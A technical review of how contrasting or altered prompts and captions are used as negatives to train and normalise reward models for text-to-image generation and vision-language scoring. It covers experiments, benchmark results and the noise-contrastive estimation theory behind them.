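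Fine-tuning reduced image quality somewhat. A majority of at least seven raters preferred the original generator's image quality in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned one's in 10%. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose from 13.97 to 16.76. It rose to 21.02 without the web images and to 26.59 with only the human-labelled images. Some of the fine-tuned generator's images were oversaturated, repeated objects or lacked variety. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar saturated images had received good labels. Prompt classification may also have contributed, since strong colours make it easier to tell a red dog from a blue one, but they did not test this.

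No generator was fine-tuned with a reward model that lacked prompt classification, so the human votes measure the benefit of the whole procedure. Using the reward model to select images, without fine-tuning the generator, produced much of that benefit. When the reward model picked the best four of sixteen images from the original generator, at least seven raters judged them a better match to the prompt than four random images in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. The fine-tuned generator's images beat these selected images on match to the prompt in 20% of comparisons and lost in 10%, but on quality they won in 3% and lost in 20%.

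### Using the altered prompts at scoring time

The next step was to apply the softmax to reward models that already existed, without retraining them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, a paper that shares two authors with the 2023 one, call this textual normalisation, or TextNorm. For an image y, a prompt x₀ and contrasting prompts x₁ to x_m, the new reward is

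r*(x₀, y) = exp( r(x₀, y) / τ ) / [ exp( r(x₀, y) / τ ) + Σⱼ exp( r(xⱼ, y) / τ ) ],

where τ is a temperature. This is the same expression as in prompt classification, but now it is the score itself. Kim and colleagues interpret it as the reward model's confidence. If "three dogs" scores almost as high as "two dogs" for an image, the model's score for "two dogs" deserves less trust.

The change has a larger effect than that interpretation suggests. A bonus for looks drops out of the classification loss during training but stays in the reward, whereas TextNorm removes it from the reward itself. In the earlier example with m = 0.4, the attractive picture of three dogs scored 3.1 under "two dogs" and 3.4 under "three dogs", while the plain picture of two dogs scored 1.9 and 0.6. With τ = 1 and "three dogs" as the only contrasting prompt, the normalised reward for "two dogs" is 43% for the attractive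 picture and 79% for the plain one, so the correct picture now scores higher. The raw score ranks the pictures correctly only if m is above 1, but the normalised score does so for any m above 0. At m = 0 the two pictures tie, because normalisation can only amplify the use a reward model already makes of the prompt.

A complete calculation would contrast the true prompt with every prompt that has a different meaning, which is impossible. Kim and colleagues argue that prompts on unrelated subjects would add almost nothing to the sum, so they use near copies of the true prompt. Simple rules are enough to produce these for counts. For more complex prompts, they gave GPT-4 examples of common errors by image generators and asked it to write captions reflecting similar errors.

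The test used 550 prompts with 50 images each, and three people had judged every match. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), starting with PickScore alone.

| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 |
| Normalised with random prompts | 0.641 |
| Normalised with prompts from GPT-4 | 0.780 |
| Normalised with prompts from GPT-4, combined with ImageReward | 0.822 |

Random prompts made the reward much worse. A prompt about a toaster doesn't help determine whether a picture has two dogs or three, but the image's score under it still enters the calculation, probably as noise. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the ideal score under a contrastive loss is a ratio between the frequencies of true and altered examples, which is a more general reason why the alternatives matter so much. With suitable prompts, normalisation alone added only 0.016. Combining two reward models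 added 0.042, so the ensemble accounts for most of the gain in TextNorm's main results. In one of those results, the full version raised AUROC on counting prompts from PickScore's 0.731 to 0.807.

Kim and colleagues scored two images for the prompt "a deer and an orange", and normalising the scores can change which image ranks first. PickScore gave the first image 0.232 and the second 0.228. But it gave the first image an even higher score, 0.236, for "a deer and two oranges", while no altered prompt scored above 0.224 for the second. Normalisation therefore puts the second image ahead when the temperature τ is low, but the first stays ahead when τ is high. ImageReward's scores for the second image conflicted with PickScore's, with 1.10 for "a deer" and only 0.38 for the full prompt, as one would expect if the orange were missing or hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues combined the two models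 because of disagreements like this. For some kinds of prompt they also subtracted a penalty that grows with the variance between the models' normalised scores.

"A deer" is also an unusual alternative, because it is true of any image that shows a deer and an orange. GPT-4's instructions included similar examples, such as "an umbrella" as a contrast to "an umbrella on top of a spoon". Such alternatives are useful for ranking images, since the shorter prompt scores relatively high when something is missing. Using them as negatives in training would be riskier, because the reward model would learn to mark down a true description for leaving something out.

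### Did normalisation reduce over-optimisation?

Kim and colleagues optimised against TextNorm and the original reward models in three ways, using Stable Diffusion v2.1. In best-of-N selection from 16, 64 and 256 images, people judged that TextNorm's choices matched the prompt better. TextNorm won two to three times as often as it lost against ImageReward and PickScore, with similar or slightly lower image quality. The images selected using BLIP-2, a general image-text model, got worse as N increased.

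Supervised fine-tuning used the ten highest-reward images out of 100 generated for each prompt. TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on how well the images matched the prompt, and image quality was comparable or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, TextNorm's advantage in matching the prompt was even larger, but image quality fell.

Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they had tuned TextNorm's settings on labels that mainly concerned the match to the prompt, and a stronger optimiser then improved that match at the expense of everything else. Another possible reason, based on the algebra, is that normalisation removes all of a(y), which contains legitimate information about image quality as well as biases. An ugly picture of two dogs can therefore score as high as a beautiful one. Adding a separate reward can restore quality. *Understanding Reward Hacking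 in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one based on the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts.

These comparisons support the claim that TextNorm gave better results on these prompts than the rewards it was built from. They are weaker evidence about how quickly the reward and true quality diverge, because Kim and colleagues did not track human judgements as optimisation increased, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model for text. Each reward model was also used to select its own stopping point, the earliest checkpoint at which it scored the largest number of images above the original generator's. A better reward could therefore help by guiding training or simply by stopping it at a better moment. The fine-tuning tests also used just 30 prompts, all from the benchmark on which Kim and colleagues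 had tuned the settings.

Combining reward models does not always remove the flaws caused by optimising a single one. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that optimising the reward model HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and that adding a CLIP score to the reward reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it.

### Taking the nearest existing prompt

Altering prompts takes rules or a language model, and either can leave traces in the wording. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided writing new prompts. Their model, LLaVA-Reward, adds a scoring layer to a vision-language model with 4.2 billion parameters. For each of a prompt's best-matching images, they searched the training data for the most similar other prompt and used it as the wrong one. They also paired each prompt with the image most similar to its best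 match. The two methods added 70,000 comparisons, for a total of 158,000.

People wrote the borrowed prompts for real use, and each is the correct prompt for its own images, so a reward model has less chance to identify a wrong prompt by its style. However, borrowing prompts gives less control over how the wrong prompt differs from the true one. The nearest prompt may differ in several details, or it may be a paraphrase that describes the image equally well. Zhou and colleagues do not describe an upper limit on similarity like the one in Contrast Instructions.

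Removing the extra comparisons lowered accuracy on the alignment part of MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs, from 66.1% to 64.5%. Zhou and colleagues removed the wrong prompts and the wrong images at once, so this modest difference reflects their combined effect. Replacing the model's special scoring layer with a simpler one had a larger effect, raising accuracy on this test to 68.2%.

LLaVA-Reward also worked well for steering a generator, which means scoring several partly finished images and continuing with the better ones. On GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.563 without steering, 0.627 with ImageReward and 0.645 with LLaVA-Reward. This result is weak evidence for the borrowed prompts, because the paper lists a different training set of 136,000 ranking pairs for steering, and because ImageReward is a much smaller and older model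 that is worse at recognising images.

### Later contrasts

Su and colleagues have since returned to training on each image with a right and a wrong prompt. Most other successors keep the contrast in the reward itself, as TextNorm does, but replace the set of altered prompts with something else.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, score each image twice, once with a desirable phrase added to its prompt and once with an undesirable one, and use the difference as the reward. The phrases typically describe style, such as "realistic photo" and "CG render". They aimed to cancel known biases in image reward models, including HPSv2's preference for reddish tones and PickScore's for purple. Raters called 8.2% of the original generator's images excellent for realism. The paper's optimisation method lowered this to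 5.9% with an ordinary reward and raised it to 38.9% with the difference as the reward. The score on GenEval, which tests object counts and positions that the phrases didn't specify, hardly moved, from 0.668 to 0.665.

*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses no contrasting prompts. It gives a frozen vision-language model the image, asks for a description, and calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of the original prompt in turn. The reward is the average log-probability. At every step the model divides its probability among all the words it could produce, so "two" competes directly with "three". The product of these probabilities is normalised over every possible text, which requires a sum that Kim and colleagues could only approximate. One wrong detail can still have little effect on the reward when the prompt is long. In a prompt of 300 tokens, lowering the probability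 of "two" from 90% to 10% reduces the reward by only 0.007. Even so, training the generator Z-Image with this reward raised its GenEval score for counting from 0.75 to 0.85 and for attaching attributes to the right objects from 0.59 to 0.73.

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares the real prompt with an empty one, using the image generator itself to score the image. It adds noise to a generated image and measures how accurately the generator can identify that noise with and without the prompt. An earlier reward used only the error with the prompt, which favoured simple images, such as those with flat backgrounds, because they are easy to restore whatever the prompt was. Among images for the same prompt, that reward had a correlation of −0.75 with complexity, and it ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 48% of the time on GenEval prompts. CANDOR's reward is the logarithm of the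 error without the prompt divided by the error with it, so any difficulty that multiplies both errors equally cancels out. Its correlation with complexity is 0.12, and it ranks the correct image higher 60% of the time.

The difference was much larger when the rewards were used for training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.69 on GenEval before this training. With the same training recipe, it scored 0.47 using the earlier reward and 0.71 using CANDOR. CANDOR's 60% accuracy is still modest, perhaps because an empty prompt is easy to beat. A prompt for two dogs can help the generator restore a picture of three, since the picture contains most of what the prompt describes.

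## What the choice of negatives teaches

Kim and colleagues' normalised reward improved slightly when they contrasted the true prompt with near copies, but got much worse when they used random prompts instead. An image paired with a wrong prompt is called a negative, and the procedure that produces these pairings is the negative sampler. The best score under a contrastive loss is the ratio of how common a pairing is among the true ones to how often the sampler produces it, so changing the sampler changes the reward, even with the same images, network and loss.

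### Telling data from noise

The ratio comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) developed to fit probability models that take too much computation to normalise. The method trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise.

For a reward model, the data are true pairings of a specification x and an output y, and the noise is whatever the negative sampler produces. Let P(x, y) be the frequency of a pairing among the true ones and Q(x, y) its frequency among the sampler's. If training uses equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives

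probability that the pairing is true = P(x, y) / ( P(x, y) + Q(x, y) ).

A classifier that outputs σ(s) reaches its lowest loss when it matches this probability, which happens at

s*(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / Q(x, y) ].

If a pairing makes up 6 in every 10,000 true pairings and 2 in every 10,000 of the sampler's, the best classifier gives it a 75% chance of being true and a score of log 3, or 1.10. Training needs only samples from P and Q, not formulas for them.

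Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that this optimum is unique as long as the noise can produce everything that occurs in the data. They also recommended noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can reject very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

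Noise-contrastive estimation has a final step that reward models leave out. It uses a known noise distribution Q, so it can add log Q back to the score and recover the data's distribution. This works well even when the noise has exactly the same distribution as the data. A reward model keeps the ratio of data to noise probabilities as its score, so such noise would make every score equal. Its negatives should instead resemble true pairings in every respect except the one the model needs to learn.

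### What a ranking loss leaves free

Prompt classification compares several prompts for one image, so it uses a ranking loss rather than a yes-or-no classification loss. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analyses both kinds. A ranking loss allows the scores to include a separate constant for each context, here the image, because the constant cancels out of the comparison. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) calls its version InfoNCE and shows that the optimal scoring function does not depend on the number of negatives.

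In prompt classification the image is the context. If the altered prompts come from a distribution q(x) that doesn't depend on the image, the best reward is

r*(x, y) = T · log [ p(x | y) / q(x) ] + c(y),

where T is the temperature and c(y) can be any function of the image. This c(y) is the output-only term that cancelled in the earlier algebra. The logarithm splits into two parts:

log [ p(x | y) / q(x) ] = log [ p(x | y) / p(x) ] + log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

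The first part measures how strongly the prompt and image go together. The second depends only on the prompt, and it disappears only if the sampler produces each prompt as often as it occurs among the true prompts. If "seven dogs" is four times as common among the altered prompts as among the true ones, then at T = 1 its best score falls by log 4, or about 1.39, even for a picture of seven dogs.

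Ordinary preference training has a similar optimum. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives a log ratio between the chosen responses and a pool of negatives, and explains that calculating it directly would take a lot of compute and be numerically unstable.

### Li and colleagues' proposition

Li and colleagues worked out the optimum for a Bradley-Terry loss on edited captions. In their main setting, the specification is an image and a request, and the output is the caption, so each edit changes the output. Prompt classification edits the specification and leaves the output unchanged. The result holds for both because it concerns the whole pairing of specification and output.

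Their training takes eight images at a time, each with a true caption and an edited one. It scores each caption with its own image, then compares every true caption's score with every edited caption's score. Only 8 of the 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own edit. Proposition 1 covers the other 56, in which the two captions come from different images.

The proof looks at any two pairings, a and b. In training, a appears as the true one and b as the negative with frequency P(a)Q(b), and the reverse happens with frequency P(b)Q(a). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches these frequencies:

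σ( β(s(a) − s(b)) ) = P(a)Q(b) / ( P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a) ).

Solving for the gap gives β(s(a) − s(b)) = log [P(a)/Q(a)] − log [P(b)/Q(b)]. One function satisfies this for every pair at once:

s*(x, y) = (1/β) · log [ P(x, y) / Q(x, y) ] + C.

β scales the score gaps, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.1. The loss also compares captions across images, so only the single constant C remains free.

The proposition assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any scoring function. It also assumes that every pairing possible under P is possible under Q, and vice versa. Li and colleagues' own sampler violates this condition because some of its negatives are captions of other images that would never occur as true captions of this one. For such pairs, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no finite optimum. In practice, the model's limits and a penalty on large weights determine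 the final score.

The 8 comparisons between a caption and its own edit also break the assumption that the two pairings are independent. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible captions, which people write 80% and 20% of the time, and an edit that always swaps them. At β = 1, the 56 cross-image comparisons alone would give a gap of log 16, or 2.77, between the two captions' rewards. Adding the other 8 lowers the gap to log 11, or 2.40, but doesn't change the ranking.

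Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, had already studied noise made by altering the data points. Their formula includes the probability of each alteration and of its reverse. If an edit rule changes "two" to "three" as often as it changes "three" to "two", these probabilities cancel. If it changes "two" to "three" twice as often as the reverse, a reward model that doesn't correct for this adds a bonus of log 2 to "two", regardless of the picture.

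Ceylan and Gutmann also showed when altered data make better noise than independent samples. For data lying close to a ring, independent samples mostly fell inside the ring, where they were easy to reject. Slightly altered real points stayed near the ring, and using them reduced the estimation error about tenfold. For simple Gaussian data, independent samples did better. True captions are probably more like the ring data, since most random combinations of words and images are obviously wrong.

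### Topic association and detail

If the negatives are captions of randomly chosen other images, the best score is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, up to a constant:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ].

PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If 1% of all captions mention a dog, but 80% of captions for dog pictures do, the PMI between a dog picture and a mention of a dog is log 80, or 4.4. Ma and Collins trace the same result to earlier work on word vectors, in which the score for two words estimates their PMI.

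Li and colleagues use a simplified model to show what PMI can miss. Each caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. The topic depends on the image, but the share of correct captions is 90% for every image and topic. With unrelated negatives, the best score for topic t and a correct caption is

log [ p(t | image) · 0.9 / ( p(t) · 0.9 ) ] = log [ p(t | image) / p(t) ].

For an incorrect caption, 0.1 replaces 0.9 in both places and cancels too. The two captions get the same score.

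Now let the negative be an edited copy that keeps the topic but turns a correct caption into an incorrect one, or the reverse. Training always treats the original as the better caption, so its label is right 90% of the time. If Δ is the score of the correct version minus that of the incorrect one, the average loss is

0.9 · log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^Δ).

When 90% of the originals are correct, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.9, which is zero at Δ = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.20. The reward model therefore still learns to prefer the correct version. With 60% of originals correct, the margin would be only 0.41, and with fewer than half correct it would be negative. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using only good images for prompt classification.

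In the model, correctness is a property of the caption alone, like good grammar. Whether a count is correct depends on the picture, so PMI does capture it. Suppose "two dogs" and "three dogs" are equally common overall, but 90% of the captions for pictures of two dogs say "two dogs" and 10% say "three dogs". For those pictures, the ideal PMI scores of the two captions also differ by log 9. Unrelated negatives are a problem for counts because training with them does little to push the scores to that ideal.

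A reward model gains little from learning to count when the negatives are random captions. Suppose there are 100 equally common subjects, each picture shows two or three of its subject, and captions always name the right subject and give the right count 90% of the time. A caption drawn at random from another picture has a different subject 99% of the time, so a reward model that strongly favours the right subject and ignores counts orders 99.5% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Its average loss is 0.0069, and learning to count would lower that to 0.0051. If the negatives change only the count, the same reward model's loss starts at 0.693 and learning to count lowers it to 0.325, an improvement 200 times as large.

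*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same problem in CLIP, whose training batches rarely contain hard negatives. It explains that methods such as NegCLIP therefore add slightly edited captions.

Speech experiments gave a similar result. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model to pick the true continuation of a recording, then tested how well its internal features identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The model could probably rule out many of the mixed-speaker negatives by voice alone. When some negatives also came from the current recording, the difference shrank to less than a percentage point.

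In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on web text to prefer a passage's true continuation to continuations of other passages. Their best score on RewardBench 2 was 0.8 points above the starting model's when they split documents only between sentences, and 7.7 points above it when splits could also fall within sentences. They attribute the larger gain to harder negatives, because the second method kept more neighbouring passages from the same document in each batch. They did not vary the source of the negatives separately from the position of the split, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

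### Training on edited captions

Li and colleagues tested these ideas with captions from PixMo, a public dataset of images with long descriptions. They kept the vision-language model Qwen3-VL frozen and trained a linear scoring layer, or head, on its internal features. The head has 2,048 weights for the 2-billion-parameter version. They produced the negatives with simple text rules and no human preference labels, but they used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer the features came from.

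| Edit | Change to the caption | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Replaces one colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 100% |
| Attribute | Replaces every colour, number and spatial word | 15% | 100% |
| Splice | Replaces the end with part of another caption | 17% | 82% |
| Shuffle | Reorders the sentences and drops about 30% | 10% | 69% |
| Cross-image | Uses another image's caption | 8% | 110% |

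In an earlier series of runs, which trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model, training with cross-image negatives alone gave 99% accuracy on pairs of the same kind but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of paired responses to questions about images. The untrained model, which picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability, scored 56.3% on that benchmark. The model trained with a mixture of same-image edits scored 58.2%.

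The 2.3-point gap between the models trained on the two kinds of negatives is weaker evidence about detail than it seems. In the benchmark's safety category, where response length strongly affects the result, the cross-image model scored 22.4% and the same-image model 45.1%. Li and colleagues' other results imply that this category makes up about a tenth of the benchmark, so the difference in safety scores could account for the whole gap. The cross-image negatives clearly did not teach the model to judge responses well, but the two models may differ mainly in how much they rely on length.

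The image version is a cleaner test. Li and colleagues edited a prompt, then used Qwen-Image to generate an image from each version with the same random seed, so that the two images would differ mainly in the edited detail. The head learned to score the image from the original prompt higher. They tested it on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, where always choosing the more common label is correct 53.2% of the time.

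| Negative images | Accuracy on the head's own kind of pair | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Image for an unrelated prompt | 93–100% | 52.7% |
| Image for an edited prompt, same seed | 79–85% | 56.0% |
| Both | 79–84% | 56.2% |

Training with unrelated images was again easy and taught the head nothing useful for the benchmark. Edited prompts helped slightly, but the gain of 2.8 points over always choosing the more common label is not conclusive, because with 1,000 test pairs each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Some training labels may also be wrong, since the image generator can draw the wrong number of objects for the original prompt. In the head's own test pairs, swapped objects were easiest to detect, at 94.4%, compared with 71.4% for near misses such as a changed colour or count.

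### Comparing edits with preference data

Li and colleagues also compared their edits with RLAIF-V, a curated set of preference pairs based on AI feedback. Each training set had 15,000 pairs. The Multimodal RewardBench scores below cover five categories and exclude safety and visual question answering. The last column excludes the 326 test items that overlap with RLAIF-V's training data.

| Training pairs | Trained part | Own held-out pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
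|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | Head only | 82.0% | 57.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Mixed edits | Head only | 92% | 58.4% | 67.9% | – |
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 55.1% | 54.4% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole model | 63.7% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

When only the head was trained, training on the edits scored higher than training on RLAIF-V, by 3 to 4 points on the first benchmark and 2 to 5 on the second. It also scored higher on VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, which are close to what RLAIF-V was designed for. But the head could barely learn the RLAIF-V pairs, scoring 55.1% on held-out examples, and training the whole model on RLAIF-V gave a better result on Multimodal RewardBench than either head trained on edits. The edits therefore seem especially suited to training a small head on frozen features, but the comparison doesn't show that they are better training data in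 general. The edits also contained more than twice as much text per pair, and Li and colleagues ran each comparison only once.

The negatives did not need to differ by exactly one fact. When Li and colleagues replaced one word, accuracy on the edited pairs was 82.0%. It rose to 97.3% with three words replaced and 99.6% with every eligible word replaced (13.6 on average), while the overall scores on both benchmarks stayed within 0.8 points. High accuracy on the training task therefore does not by itself show that the negatives are useless. It matters which features make the task easy, and here even the easiest negatives differed from the originals in facts about the same image.

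### Differences the sampler should not introduce

A model could write the negatives instead, which would give more natural errors than word substitution. Li and colleagues tried this, using a human caption as the better output and Qwen3-VL's own caption of the same image as the worse one. The head trained on these pairs scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing.

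The density ratio explains what went wrong. With these pairs, the best score is the log of how likely a person is to write a caption, divided by how likely the model is to write it. Every difference between human and machine writing affects this ratio, including length and style. The benchmark compares only model-written responses, and the more human-looking response was more often the worse one. Another run used pairs in which the better output was the model's own caption and the worse one was an edited copy of it. The head trained on those pairs scored 68.9%, so model-written captions were not the problem in themselves.

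Edits that preserve length do not stop it from influencing a reward model's scores. In Li and colleagues' training set, negatives are on average about 5% shorter than the originals. More importantly, 56 of every 64 comparisons are between captions of different images, and those captions can differ greatly in length. Trained with the same recipe, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on the length-sensitive safety category and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. In separate runs, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger one. The sampler left the influence of length undetermined, and the two models learned to score length in opposite directions.

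### Two heads from the same edits

Corollary 1 describes the head that training produces when it can only weight existing features. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the features of the true and edited captions, each with its image, and let d = h⁺ − h⁻. With an equal penalty of strength λ on all weights, the best weights w* satisfy

w* = (β/λ) · average of [ σ(−β w*·d) · d ].

The factor σ(−β w*·d) is the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. The corollary assumes ordinary gradient descent with a fixed penalty. Li and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates and can converge to a different solution, so the formula only approximates their trained heads.

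The formula shows how two heads can tie on one test and disagree on another. Suppose one sampler changes colours three times as often as counts, and another changes counts three times as often as colours. If each edit changes only its own feature, by one unit, and the penalty is strong, the head trained with the first sampler gives colour about three times as much weight as count, and the other head does the reverse. Both heads choose correctly when two captions differ only in colour or only in count, but they disagree when one caption has the right colour and the other has the right count.

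Li and colleagues ranked their edited pairs by how much the edit lowered CLIP's similarity score between image and caption. Using the 2-billion-parameter model, they trained one head on 15,000 pairs from the quarter with the smallest drops and another on 15,000 pairs from the quarter with the largest. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the small-drop head scored 59.7% and the large-drop head 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the large-drop head did better on hallucination questions, 78.4% to 72.0%, but the small-drop head did better on reasoning questions, 63.4% to 56.8%.

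The hallucination part has 749 pairs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. The reasoning part has only 317, so that reversal is less certain. With the 4-billion-parameter model and 5,000 pairs per head, the head trained on the larger drops again did better on hallucination, 76.5% to 72.1%, although it was also 1.6 points ahead on Multimodal RewardBench.

The split depends on where an edit falls in the caption as well as on whether CLIP can recognise it. CLIP processes at most 77 tokens, while the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after CLIP's cutoff and could not change its score. Li and colleagues drew the quarter with the smallest drops from these pairs, so one head learned from edits late in the caption and the other from edits early enough for CLIP to process. The gap supports the claim that the choice of pairs changes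 the reward, but it doesn't show which kinds of visual detail made the difference.

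## One output, two instructions: image and agent rewards

A shared-output pair can be a training example as well as a test. If the output y satisfies the specification x₁ but not x₂, the loss is

loss = − log σ( r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) ).

This is the prompt-classification loss with a single altered prompt and a temperature of 1. Su and colleagues call these examples CrossPairs and mix them with ordinary preference data to train an image reward model. Robotics researchers have built similar examples by pairing a video of a robot succeeding at its task with an instruction for a different task.

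Prompt classification can compare many altered prompts at once, while a pair includes only one, so whoever builds a dataset of pairs decides in advance how much of the training goes to counts, colours or positions. Pairs are easier to combine with preference data, because both can use the same loss and scoring layer. They also don't restrict scores to between 0 and 1, as the 2023 prompt-classification model did, so the probability of the true prompt can approach 100% and training can concentrate on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

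Before CrossPairs, *ByteEdit* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this format to train a reward model for an image-editing system, with about 40,000 triplets of one image and two captions. Ren and colleagues searched a large web dataset for images whose captions CLIP scored as poor matches, had a vision-language model write a more accurate caption for each, and used the original as the wrong one. The two captions differ in many ways at once. Because the right captions are all machine-written and the wrong ones all come from the web, the reward model could have learned to recognise the style. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they paired human captions with a model's. Ren and colleagues tested this reward only in combination with rewards for beauty and for coherence with the rest of the picture.

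### Why gentler training did not preserve visual accuracy

Su and colleagues turned to CrossPairs after finding that preference training made reward models worse at recognising details. They reproduced the problem in a small vision-language model, Qwen3-2B. Training on ImageRewardDB, a set of ordinary preference pairs, raised the model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 55.3% to 66.3% but lowered its average on eight caption tests from 85.4% to 78.4%. This training updated the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its parameters, and added a linear layer that outputs the score.

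Su and colleagues tried two kinds of smaller update, which should preserve more of the original model. One was LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, here 8 or 2, and the other was updating only the last four layers. These versions kept slightly more visual accuracy, but they predicted preferences less well, and none came near the original model on the caption tests. Early checkpoints did worse on those tests than later ones, so training for too long doesn't by itself explain the drop in performance. The early checkpoints may do worse because the scoring layer starts with random weights and takes time to learn to use information from the rest of the model.

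Weight merging averages the original and fine-tuned models:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · original + λ · fine-tuned.

On other tasks, merged models often do better than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict. The same was true here for preference accuracy, although the fine-tuned model alone (λ = 1) was still best. On the caption tests, the merged models fell below that line, especially when λ was small. The original model has no scoring layer, so every merged model used the fine-tuned model's layer, which may not suit weights close to the original's.

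The third remedy, training the model's probability of answering "Yes" instead of a scoring layer, kept most of the visual accuracy but predicted preferences less well. The loss may explain some of that shortfall. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the model can never give the preferred image more than a 73% chance of winning, however clear the choice.

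No remedy gave good results on both measures, so Su and colleagues decided to change the data.

### Turning questions into pairs

Su and colleagues build CrossPairs from visual question answering datasets, which already contain images with known facts about them. They rewrite a correct answer as a caption, then change a fact to produce the wrong caption. If the question is how many dogs a photograph shows and the answer is two, the wrong caption says one or three. The full training set has 157,209 pairs.

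| Source | Images | Change in the wrong caption | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Rendered geometric shapes | Two objects exchange attributes | 8,750 |
| SpatialSense | Photographs | Opposite relation, such as right for left | 9,712 |
| VSR | Photographs | Opposite relation | 6,664 |
| TallyQA | Photographs | Count is off by one | 10,318 |
| ColorSwap | AI-generated images | Two objects exchange colours | 2,000 |
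| ImageRewardDB | AI-generated images | None (ordinary preference pairs) | 119,765 |

Most of these images are photographs or rendered scenes with labelled contents. This avoids a problem in prompt classification, where the generated image may not match the original prompt. The wrong captions are also close to the true ones, so a reward model can't reject them by topic. In ColorSwap, each caption is true of one image and false of another, so a reward model can't identify the true caption from the wording alone. The other sources don't guarantee this.

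Su and colleagues define the image-only part of the reward as the reward's average over prompts. This part cancels in CrossPairs, so they neither encourage nor discourage a bias towards attractive images. Ordinary preference pairs, which make up 76% of the mixture, still encourage that bias wherever people chose the more attractive image.

The mixture's proportions reflect the sizes of the available sources. Su and colleagues leave open how the share of CrossPairs should change with more preference data or a larger model.

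### What the pairs added

The next table compares two reward models, which differ only in whether their training data included CrossPairs, with Qwen3-2B before training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Human preferences | Average of eight caption tests | Winoground | WhatsUp, position | CVBench, relations | CVBench, counting | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 82.8 |
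| Preference pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 82.9 |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 90.2 |

CrossPairs brought the average almost exactly back to its original level without making preference prediction worse, but the effect varied a lot between tests. The counting score rose well above its original level, while Winoground recovered only about half of its loss. Accuracy on relations in CVBench fell by another 4.4 points, even though the training data included over 16,000 pairs about spatial relations.

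The caption tests have the same form as the new training data, so some improvement on them is unsurprising. MJ-Bench is more informative because there the reward model picks which of two generated images fits a prompt better. CrossPairs raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Counting and spatial relations gained the most, at 8.9 and 7.9 points. Accuracy on actions also rose by 6.9 points, even though no wrong caption in the training data was designed to change an action. As with prompt classification, training the model to choose between prompts helped it choose between images.

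Accuracy on ordinary preferences hardly changed. On 500 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a preference dataset that neither model had trained on, it was 63.6% with CrossPairs and 63.2% without, a difference of two pairs. Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training complement each other. Preference accuracy also reveals little about a reward model's use of the prompt, since two models with the same score on ImageRewardDB differed by 5.6 points at matching images to prompts.

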